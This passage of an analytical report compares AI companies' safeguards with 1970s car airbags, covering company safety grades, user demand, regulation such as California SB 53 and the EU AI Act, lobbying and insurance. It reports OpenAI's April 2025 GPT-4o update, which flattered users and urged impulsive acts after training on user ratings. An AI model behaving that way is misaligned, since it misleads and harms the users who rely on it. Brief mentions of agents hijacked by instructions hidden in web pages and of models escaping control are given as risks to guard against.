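|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The average for these eight companies fell from 1.56 to 1.39, mostly because of xAI and DeepSeek. The scores of three of the companies that weakened their pause pledges barely changed, and Meta's rose. Either these companies improved in other ways, or a pause pledge has little influence on a grade that covers so much else. The institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so small differences between the editions mean little.

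Mistral, a French company new to the index, came last. It told Axios that the method penalises developers who publish their models openly and leave customers to add their own safety controls. None of the audits can verify what happens inside a company, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

### The evidence about motives

In the airbag dispute, the best evidence of motive came from private records such as Nixon's tapes and Flanigan's memos. Estes also admitted that General Motors "didn't really push" airbags. AI developers have made more admissions so far, but few of their private records have become public.

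| What changed | Stated reason | Evidence of commercial pressure | Restored or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing time, by April 2025 | Better automated tests and more frequent releases | Accounts from eight people | Automated tests with expert checks |
| OpenAI's tracking of persuasion, April 2025 | It did not meet new criteria | Little | Usage rules and investigations |
| OpenAI's requirements if rivals are less careful, April 2025 | Rivals may change the overall risk | The clause itself | Conditions on using the clause |
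| Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | The release was experimental | Timing only | Published about three weeks later |
| ChatGPT's mental health restrictions, October 2025 | They annoyed other users, and new tools were available | Altman's own explanation | New tools, according to OpenAI |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Competition, unclear tests and lack of regulation | The company's own statement | Risk Reports and a roadmap |

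Most of these cases involve speed and competition. General Motors said too few people wanted airbags, but AI customers do not appear to have asked for shorter tests or a weaker pause pledge. Only the change to ChatGPT clearly involved customers' preferences.

Former employees and directors of OpenAI testified under oath in *Musk v. OpenAI*, a trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its charitable mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI, and another team that worked on keeping such AI under human control. Piedmont Exedra reports that OpenAI gave the staff a chance to find other jobs in the company, but that Campbell saw none that would let her continue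 the work she wanted to do.

Her testimony supports the view that OpenAI's priorities changed, but she did not say that anyone closed the teams to save money or speed up a product. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power, but said the mission did not necessarily need it. She also said Musk's company probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

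According to a trial report on SarkariForms, former OpenAI board member Tasha McCauley testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had wrongly claimed to have legal advice that GPT-4 Turbo did not need review by an internal safety board before its launch in India. McCauley was on the board that fired Altman in 2023, and her account, even if accurate, does not establish why he made the claim.

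David Schizer, a law professor and expert witness for Musk, said that a charity's board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He based his opinion on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume, and he estimated that he had been paid at least $300,000. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in video testimony that Altman did not always tell the truth.

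Musk testified that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit. Altman said that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI argued that Musk, who runs his own AI company, was suing mainly to damage a competitor. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict does not settle why OpenAI shortened its tests.

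A message from a manager cutting a test short to meet a launch date would be much stronger evidence of commercial pressure than anything in these accounts of the trial. If such messages exist, they may take a long time to become public, as Flanigan's memos did.

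## Do AI users want safety features?

An airbag mostly protects the people who paid for it and their families, so a well-informed buyer has a selfish reason to want one. In December 1974 NHTSA estimated that airbags would save 8,900 more lives per model year than seat belts with a reminder. Americans bought about 10 million new cars a year, so this meant one life for every 1,100 cars. In 1972 NHTSA had estimated that each road death cost society $200,700. At that value, the airbags in one car were worth about $179, not counting any injuries they prevented.

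The agency had assumed that airbags with lap belts would cost $210. The 8,900 lives are a gain over ordinary belts, so their value should be compared with the extra price of airbags over those belts, which was at least $110. On these figures, airbags were worth roughly their extra price. With the 3,200 lives that later measurements imply, the value falls to $64 a car. But buyers valued their own lives far more highly than the government did. At the value that Rohlfs and colleagues estimated from used-car sales, even the less effective airbag would be worth about $3,200 in later dollars.

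Many AI safeguards protect people who never use the product. Suppose a filter against weapons advice has a total value of the same $179 per paying customer, but protects everyone in the world equally. OpenAI had 50 million paying subscribers in February 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. The filter would be worth about $9 billion in all, or $1.10 to each of the world's 8 billion people, so a subscriber who considered only her own benefit would pay no more than $1.10 for it. In general, if a safeguard is worth *B* per customer and protects *N* people equally, and the company has *n* customers, each customer's share is *B* × *n*/*N*.

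Even $1.10 is too high, because it assumes that one subscriber's payment keeps the filter on for everyone. If the filter were optional, like General Motors' airbag, an honest customer who bought it would protect nobody, because she would never have asked how to make a nerve agent. The few people who meant to ask would decline the filter. It works only if the developer applies it to every customer, and most of them will notice it only when it blocks a harmless request.

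Safeguards that protect the user are more like airbags. A chatbot that steers a suicidal person towards help, or declines to praise a terrible plan, benefits its user. But the user may not want that protection at the moment it matters. When the user is a teenager, the person who most wants the protection is often a parent, who is not in the conversation.

Americans object most to AI being able to do things that hurt other people. In YouGov's *AI Usage*, an April 2026 poll of 1,082 adult US citizens, 76 percent were against AI giving instructions for making weapons and 7 percent were in favour. For "undressed" images of real adults, 76 percent were against and 11 percent in favour. Opposition was weaker for definitive medical diagnoses, with 59 percent against and 18 percent in favour, and slightly more people supported investment advice than opposed it. Customers therefore have the least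 selfish reason to pay for the safeguards with the broadest support.

### What users liked about GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains a model by scoring its answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the change weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

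Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it when their reactions were compared with everyone else's. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It launched the update because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update, which took about a day.

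General Motors had taken weak sales as a reason to drop the airbag, and OpenAI took strong approval as a reason to release the update. Neither figure measured whether the product was good for the customer. OpenAI discovered its mistake within days, partly because it could watch how people used the model and partly because many complained. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to deluded users, many people found the model too flattering to use.

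Users may not want as much flattery as the small trial suggested. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about things like investments and charitable giving. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot, and others to one told to be more flattering. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was inclined to do, and the flattering one was 59 points more likely. People rated the more flattering chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already supply about as much flattery as people want.

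Their participants made quick decisions with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas some ChatGPT users had spent months talking to GPT-4o about their lives. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people missed the old model that Altman brought it back for paying users. A campaign called Keep4o later fought to preserve it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), an analysis of the campaigners' posts, lists calls to stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour, including safety mechanisms, as one category of their demands. The campaigners who made these calls strongly preferred fewer safeguards of the kind meant to protect them.

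### Controls that parents have to turn on

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. They are an optional extra, like the airbag of 1974, but free. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours or turn off features such as voice mode. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* explains that both have to take part and that the teenager can disconnect the accounts at any time, though the parent is notified.

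There seems to be no public count of how many families have linked their accounts, but there are reasons to expect a low number. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey from autumn 2025, 51 percent of American parents said their teenager used chatbots, and about three in ten were not sure. A parent who doesn't know that a child uses ChatGPT is unlikely to set up controls for it. The Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit, found in *Parents Are Underestimating Their Kids' Digital Lives* that families were more likely to have household rules than technical controls for every kind of device it asked about.

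If few families use the controls, that would be weak evidence about whether parents want their children protected. OpenAI has since stopped relying on parents alone. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* describes a version for teenagers that is more cautious by default about subjects such as sexual roleplay and unhealthy dieting, with parental controls as a separate safeguard. Chrysler made a similar choice when it made airbags standard in its cars.

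### Did customers reward Anthropic for its limits?

In February 2026 some Americans switched chatbots over a company's limits on how its AI could be used. Anthropic lost its Defense Department contract on 27 February for keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the next day. Claude reached first place in American app downloads that same day, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). By another count, ChatGPT still had more downloads that day, and Claude was first only in Apple's ranking.

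*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the app data company Sensor Tower. The number of Americans removing ChatGPT nearly quadrupled on the Saturday. Claude's American downloads rose by 37 percent on the Friday and another 51 percent the next day. But ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were only 2 percent below the previous week. ChatGPT had roughly ten times as many daily American users as Claude, so even that small loss was equal to about a fifth of Claude's audience, and a boycott with little effect on a large company can therefore be very valuable to a small competitor.

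It is uncertain how much of Claude's growth came from the dispute. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from a competing data company, attributes the growth largely to a better product and paid advertising. Claude's share of daily users among seven leading chatbot apps in the United States rose from about 1.5 percent in January to nearly 4 percent in February. The dispute cannot explain most of that rise, because the contract ended with only one day left in February. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* points out that Anthropic had also run a Super Bowl advertisement. ChatGPT's share of the American market for chatbot apps had already fallen from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in the year to January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. Still, advertising does not easily explain why so many people deleted ChatGPT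 on one particular Saturday.

The growth lasted. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) cites card payments by about 28 million Americans, which show the number of people paying for Claude rising by roughly 75 percent between January and mid-May. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. Six months later, 25 percent paid only for Claude and 5 percent only for ChatGPT. None of this payment data records why people subscribed or cancelled.

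These limits mainly protect people other than the subscriber, so the episode is some evidence that customers will act on behalf of strangers. But some may have feared being surveilled themselves, or simply disliked the Trump administration. Customers were also reacting to a public fight between a company and a government, which is much easier to follow than the quality of a filter.

Users of xAI's chatbot Grok reacted differently to the scandal over its sexual images. According to Apptopia, Grok's share of daily American users rose from 12 percent in August 2025 to more than 15 percent in February 2026, with the international outcry midway through that period. Grok lost 28 percent of its daily American users between April and June, but only months after the scandal. Most of the people harmed were those shown in the images rather than Grok's customers.

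### What people say they would pay

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, estimated how much users would pay for some protections. Zou, who works for a company called Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each user was shown two imaginary subscriptions six times, and each time could choose one or neither. The subscriptions differed in price, whether staff might read the user's conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers included advertising. Zou compared the effect of each feature on people's choices with the effect of one extra dollar a month.

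On average, people would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid advertising and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For the most sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review. These are substantial sums for subscriptions that commonly cost $10 to $20 a month. But price was the main reason for 38 percent of the choices, a larger share than any protection, and only 18 percent of users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

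The figures probably overstate demand, because Zou left out cases where people chose neither subscription. About a third of the ChatGPT users in the sample had a paid plan, compared with 5.6 percent of users worldwide, which Willison calculated from OpenAI's figures. Most Americans are not willing to pay for AI at all (Broderick, 2026, *Most Americans use AI, but few are willing to pay for it*).

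Zou's experiment was about privacy, which benefits the person who pays. A similar experiment on safeguards against self-harm or weapons advice would be very useful, but nobody seems to have published one. The result on human review is also a concern for safety, because it suggests customers would pay to remove a safeguard that protects others. Developers sometimes need staff to read suspicious conversations to find out whether someone is planning an attack.

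Other surveys asked less exact questions, but they give some idea of how willingness to pay differs from support for regulation. Gallup asked about regulation, as did the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for it. MediaPost's *In Transparency We Trust, All Others Would Pay Cash* (2026) reports a study of consumers' trust in brands. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Survey Finds 76.7% of Free AI Users Would Switch* (2026) reports a telephone poll by Taiwan's competition regulator. *AI chatbots* (2026) is a survey by F-Secure, which sells security software.

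| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80 percent for the rules, 9 percent for speed |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Mandatory standards for the most advanced AI, or no regulation | 78 percent for standards, 8 percent for no regulation |
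| MediaPost | Consumers, 2026 | Would you pay brands more for AI transparency? | About half would, by 7 percent on average |
| EconoTimes | Users of free AI plans in Taiwan, May 2026 | Would you switch to another free service if quality fell? | 76.7 percent would |
| F-Secure | 1,500 people in the US and UK, April 2026 | Concerns about chatbots, and how often people use them | 83.9 percent of those using chatbots at least weekly had two or more concerns |

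People outside the United States also support rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in several countries to judge hypothetical regulations, and they generally preferred safety to innovation and public rules to self-regulation by companies. The preference was strongest among people who saw AI as risky and likely to affect them personally. People support rules even though few trust the government to write good ones. In February 2026, only 5 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that they had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Confidence in companies was little higher, at 8 percent.

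A person can sensibly vote for a safety rule and refuse to pay for the same protection in a shop. Accepting a slightly worse chatbot makes the world safer if a rule makes everyone do it, but not if one customer does it alone. But the polls on regulation also make it look easy to support, because slower development is a vague drawback and none of the questions mentioned a higher subscription price or more refusals. In 1983 only about a third of new car buyers wanted an airbag rule when pollsters mentioned its price.

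### Business customers and the claim that safety sells

A business has stronger reasons to pay for some safeguards, because it bears more of the harm when they fail. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose its reputation or face a penalty. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of how much safety such a market produces.

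In Tsoy's model, one AI developer sells access to several competing companies. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, which reduces accidents for all the companies. It then bargains with each company over a fee. Each company can pay for extra safety training of its own before competing for customers. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Because part of its extra profit comes from those rivals, competition usually leads the companies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits.

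The developer may spend too little on safety because it collects only part of the benefit. Suppose safety training would cost the developer $1 million and save its customers $1.5 million. If the developer can bargain for half of that saving in higher fees, it loses $250,000, even though the training is worth doing. Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes. A travel agency would have even less reason to pay for protection against a nerve-agent attack, since almost none of the victims would be its customers.

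Customers do seem to want reliability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reliability and security concerns among the main obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. For example, an outsider could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. A company that solved this problem would have safer agents and would probably sell more of them. But the statement is the view of people who study safety, and a survey of companies that had bought or rejected agents would be stronger evidence.

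Anthropic has long claimed that its mission and commercial interests align. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a study of different routes to highly capable AI, suggests from the rush to download Claude that this may be truer than critics assumed. But the same dispute threatened Anthropic's business sales. The Defense Department had said it would label the company a supply chain risk if it refused, which would have barred government contractors from working with Anthropic. A limit on military use can attract some private subscribers but force large customers to leave even if they never objected to it.

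"Safety sells" is therefore a reasonable claim about safeguards that make a product more dependable for the buyer. Whether safeguards that protect strangers also help sell a product depends on publicity and on customers' consciences.

### How could a user tell?

An airbag owner could at least read about a driver who had survived a crash. When a filter stops an attack, there is no such story to read because the attack never happens. Users do see the filter's mistakes. Most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless, so nearly everyone who encounters it will have a complaint. Even a small annoyance adds up when people use a product constantly. Airbags avoided this problem, but *Mandatory Passive Restraint Systems in Automobiles*, a background paper for Congress, raised it about the discomfort of belts over hundreds of hours of driving a year.

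Users are also poor judges of how a model generally behaves. In an experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people made choices about risk, money and fairness, then earned rewards for predicting what a chatbot would choose in the same situations. They overestimated how closely its choices would match people's. In the F-Secure survey, 42 percent of users said they sometimes could not tell whether an answer was accurate, and more than a third rarely or never checked an answer that sounded confident.

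About 60 percent of the people in Zou's survey did not even know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know took more steps to protect themselves, and knowing made more difference than being one point more concerned on a five-point scale. According to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), 86 percent of American users regularly used only one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, so few people are in a position to compare products.

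Car buyers faced the same difficulty until 1979, when NHTSA began publishing crash-test results for individual models. It turned these into star ratings in the 1990s. NHTSA runs the tests itself, and every car hits the same barrier at the same speed with the same dummies inside. By contrast, each AI developer chooses the tests for its own system cards and reports its own results. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies from outside, but its index covers their policies and conduct more than the behaviour of particular models.

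In a closer equivalent, independent testers would run the same conversations with every major chatbot. To rate protection against self-harm, they could pose as distressed teenagers in long conversations and publish how often each model responded safely. They should also publish how often each model refused harmless questions, since a model could otherwise earn a perfect score by refusing everything. They would have to keep the exact conversations secret, or developers could train their models to pass those particular tests. For weapons advice, they might publish only a grade, because a detailed list of failures would help attackers.

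AI ratings would also go out of date much faster than car ratings. A car sold in May has the same airbag in July, but OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and didn't announce in advance the one that made it flatter users. Testers would need to repeat the test after every significant update, and developers would need to tell them when one was coming.

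## How rules, insurers and lobbying differ for AI

When General Motors stopped selling airbags in 1976, NHTSA still had the power to require passive restraints in every new car. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, no carmaker could sell a new car that failed a federal safety standard. The act also required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects, and the 1974 law that banned the ignition interlock required them to fix those defects for free.

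No American agency has that kind of standing power over AI models. A developer's decision to drop a safeguard is usually final unless customers, a court or a public scandal changes it.

| | Cars in the 1970s | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Effect on the case for keeping safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Federal and binding | Mostly written by developers | Stronger |
| Lobbying | Carmakers mostly on one side | Developers fund opposing sides | Slightly weaker |
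| Insurers | Paid for injuries and campaigned for airbags | Many are excluding AI risks | Stronger |
| Harm data | Police reports and a national count of deaths | Partial and mostly confidential | Stronger for rare disasters |
| Undoing a mistake, hosted model | Years | Hours or days | Weaker |
| Undoing a mistake, published model | Recalls, which were slow | No recall possible | Much stronger |

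### State laws on frontier AI

*California SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law on frontier AI now in force. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping control.

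Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it can rewrite the framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not specify what counts as a good justification. If Standard 208 had worked this way, General Motors could have written its own airbag rule in 1974 and withdrawn it in 1976, giving poor sales as the justification.

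When a developer changes its framework, SB 53 requires only that it publish the new version and its reasons. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause.

The law is stricter about disclosure. A developer must now publish its report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model. Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably be illegal today if the model was above the computing threshold, although Google might argue that an experimental release was mainly for evaluation, which the law exempts. OpenAI could no longer skip a report by deciding for itself that a model like GPT-4.1 is not "frontier", because the law defines the term.

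A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest developer that can face it, and much less for the largest.

SB 53 does not cover ChatGPT's restrictions for people with mental health problems, because a suicide does not meet its definition of a catastrophic risk. A separate California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, is closer to an airbag requirement. Since January 2026, companies that operate such a chatbot in the state must have a protocol to prevent it from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. A company could weaken its protocol but could not legally drop it, and people injured by a violation can sue.

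New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of SB 53. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). They must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, says a new state office can also write rules requiring further reports.

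Legislators cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalties by 90% before the law took effect, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state is still hiring people to enforce it. The new office got its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, and the governor said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. A third state law, Illinois's SB 315, also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

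### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes a stronger duty than any of these state laws. Since August 2025, developers that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe have had to test them and to assess and reduce the serious risks they pose. For models already on sale at that point, the deadline is August 2027. A developer that removed a safeguard needed to control a serious risk could therefore break the law even if it announced and explained the change. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are the closest equivalent to NHTSA's, though the Commission has had them for only a few months.

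A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Every signatory must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code in July 2025, three months after it had stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework. The two categories are not identical, but a European rule brought back part of what OpenAI had dropped.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing a different part of the act, the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal kept the duty to control the most serious risks of powerful models.

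### Federal orders without a federal law

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine certain models before other partners receive them. The order disclaims any power to require licences or advance approval, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

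The administration has been more forceful than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. In July, two people told CNBC that the White House was dictating which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

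The government finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September, or when Conner wrote in October. NHTSA had to publish its rules and record its reasons, which allowed the insurers to challenge it in the *State Farm* case. An unpublished framework might keep a dangerous model off the market, but outsiders cannot check whether officials are applying it consistently or have relaxed it. Officials may not always want more safeguards, as Anthropic's loss of its Defense Department contract shows.

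In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a safety accord with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the approach as self-regulatory. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

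Stan points out that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. The companies also choose the auditors and write the standards. An auditor could still discover that a company had quietly dropped a control, which would be an improvement if the auditor were free to publish it. Based on what companies had disclosed, Wang and colleagues found that they kept only about half of their commitments to the previous administration.

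### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals that would go much further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. It would let a developer drop a safeguard unless the regulator thought the resulting model dangerous enough to block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under both bills, independent organisations would do the testing.

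The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, so a company could not drop a safeguard it needed to meet them. The regulator could also limit how fast a model's abilities grow, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Celeste Maloy, the draft's only Republican sponsor, said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work.

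Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three but object that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. A similar delay allowed a new president to cancel the Adams rule of 1977 before any car had to comply. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act after July 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until after the next president took office in January 2029, but the emergency power would be available almost immediately.

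These bills are a long way from becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will control the next Congress.

Other proposals deal with single safeguards. A bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would make that safeguard mandatory, as the 1991 airbag law did for airbags.

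### What developers lobby for

The first big fight was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and required them to be able to shut it down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that these rules should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it.

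Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened the experts whose report led to SB 53, which an analysis for the California Legislature described as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The law mostly requires a developer to explain its actions, whereas the vetoed bill might have stopped it from dropping an essential safeguard.

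Developers have since concentrated on the relationship between state and federal law. Their main argument, that one national rule would be better than fifty different ones, has some merit. A hosted model is the same product in every state, yet a developer will soon have 15 days to report an incident to California and 72 hours to report it to New York. The 1966 act gave carmakers a similar advantage by stopping states from setting their own standard on any matter that a federal standard already covered. But carmakers still had to meet the federal standard, whereas a law that cancelled state AI rules without replacing them would leave developers with no state or federal rules to meet.

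Congress has repeatedly considered something close to this. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). The Justice Department then joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

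In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The original FRONTIER Act followed in July, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes its aim as uniform national standards instead of a patchwork. By December no leading bill still included a plan to override stronger state laws. In September a coalition of opponents, including Consumer Reports and Nader's group Public Citizen, had asked the Senate to set binding standards, make audits compulsory and leave states free to add their own rules, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

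The developers' spending on lobbying has grown quickly, according to federal disclosures. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic reported $280,000 and $720,000 for the same years. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million that year, but much of it was for lobbying on subjects other than AI.

Election spending is far larger. Leading the Future, a political committee whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It favours a single set of light national rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Hashim and colleagues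 expect AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed what the industry spent in 2026.

In the 1970s, by contrast, no big American carmaker paid to elect supporters of an airbag rule. Division among developers helps legislators, because when one company claims a rule is impossible, another with technical knowledge can contradict it. But a developer that supports regulation in general may still want weak rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now.

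European companies have lobbied mainly to delay the AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the act for two years. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Meta declined to sign the code of practice, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

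### Insurers are mostly stepping back

Car insurers campaigned for airbags because they were already paying for crash injuries. No equivalent group of companies regularly pays for AI's harms, and some insurers are trying to avoid covering them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. The *Financial Times* had reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude them.

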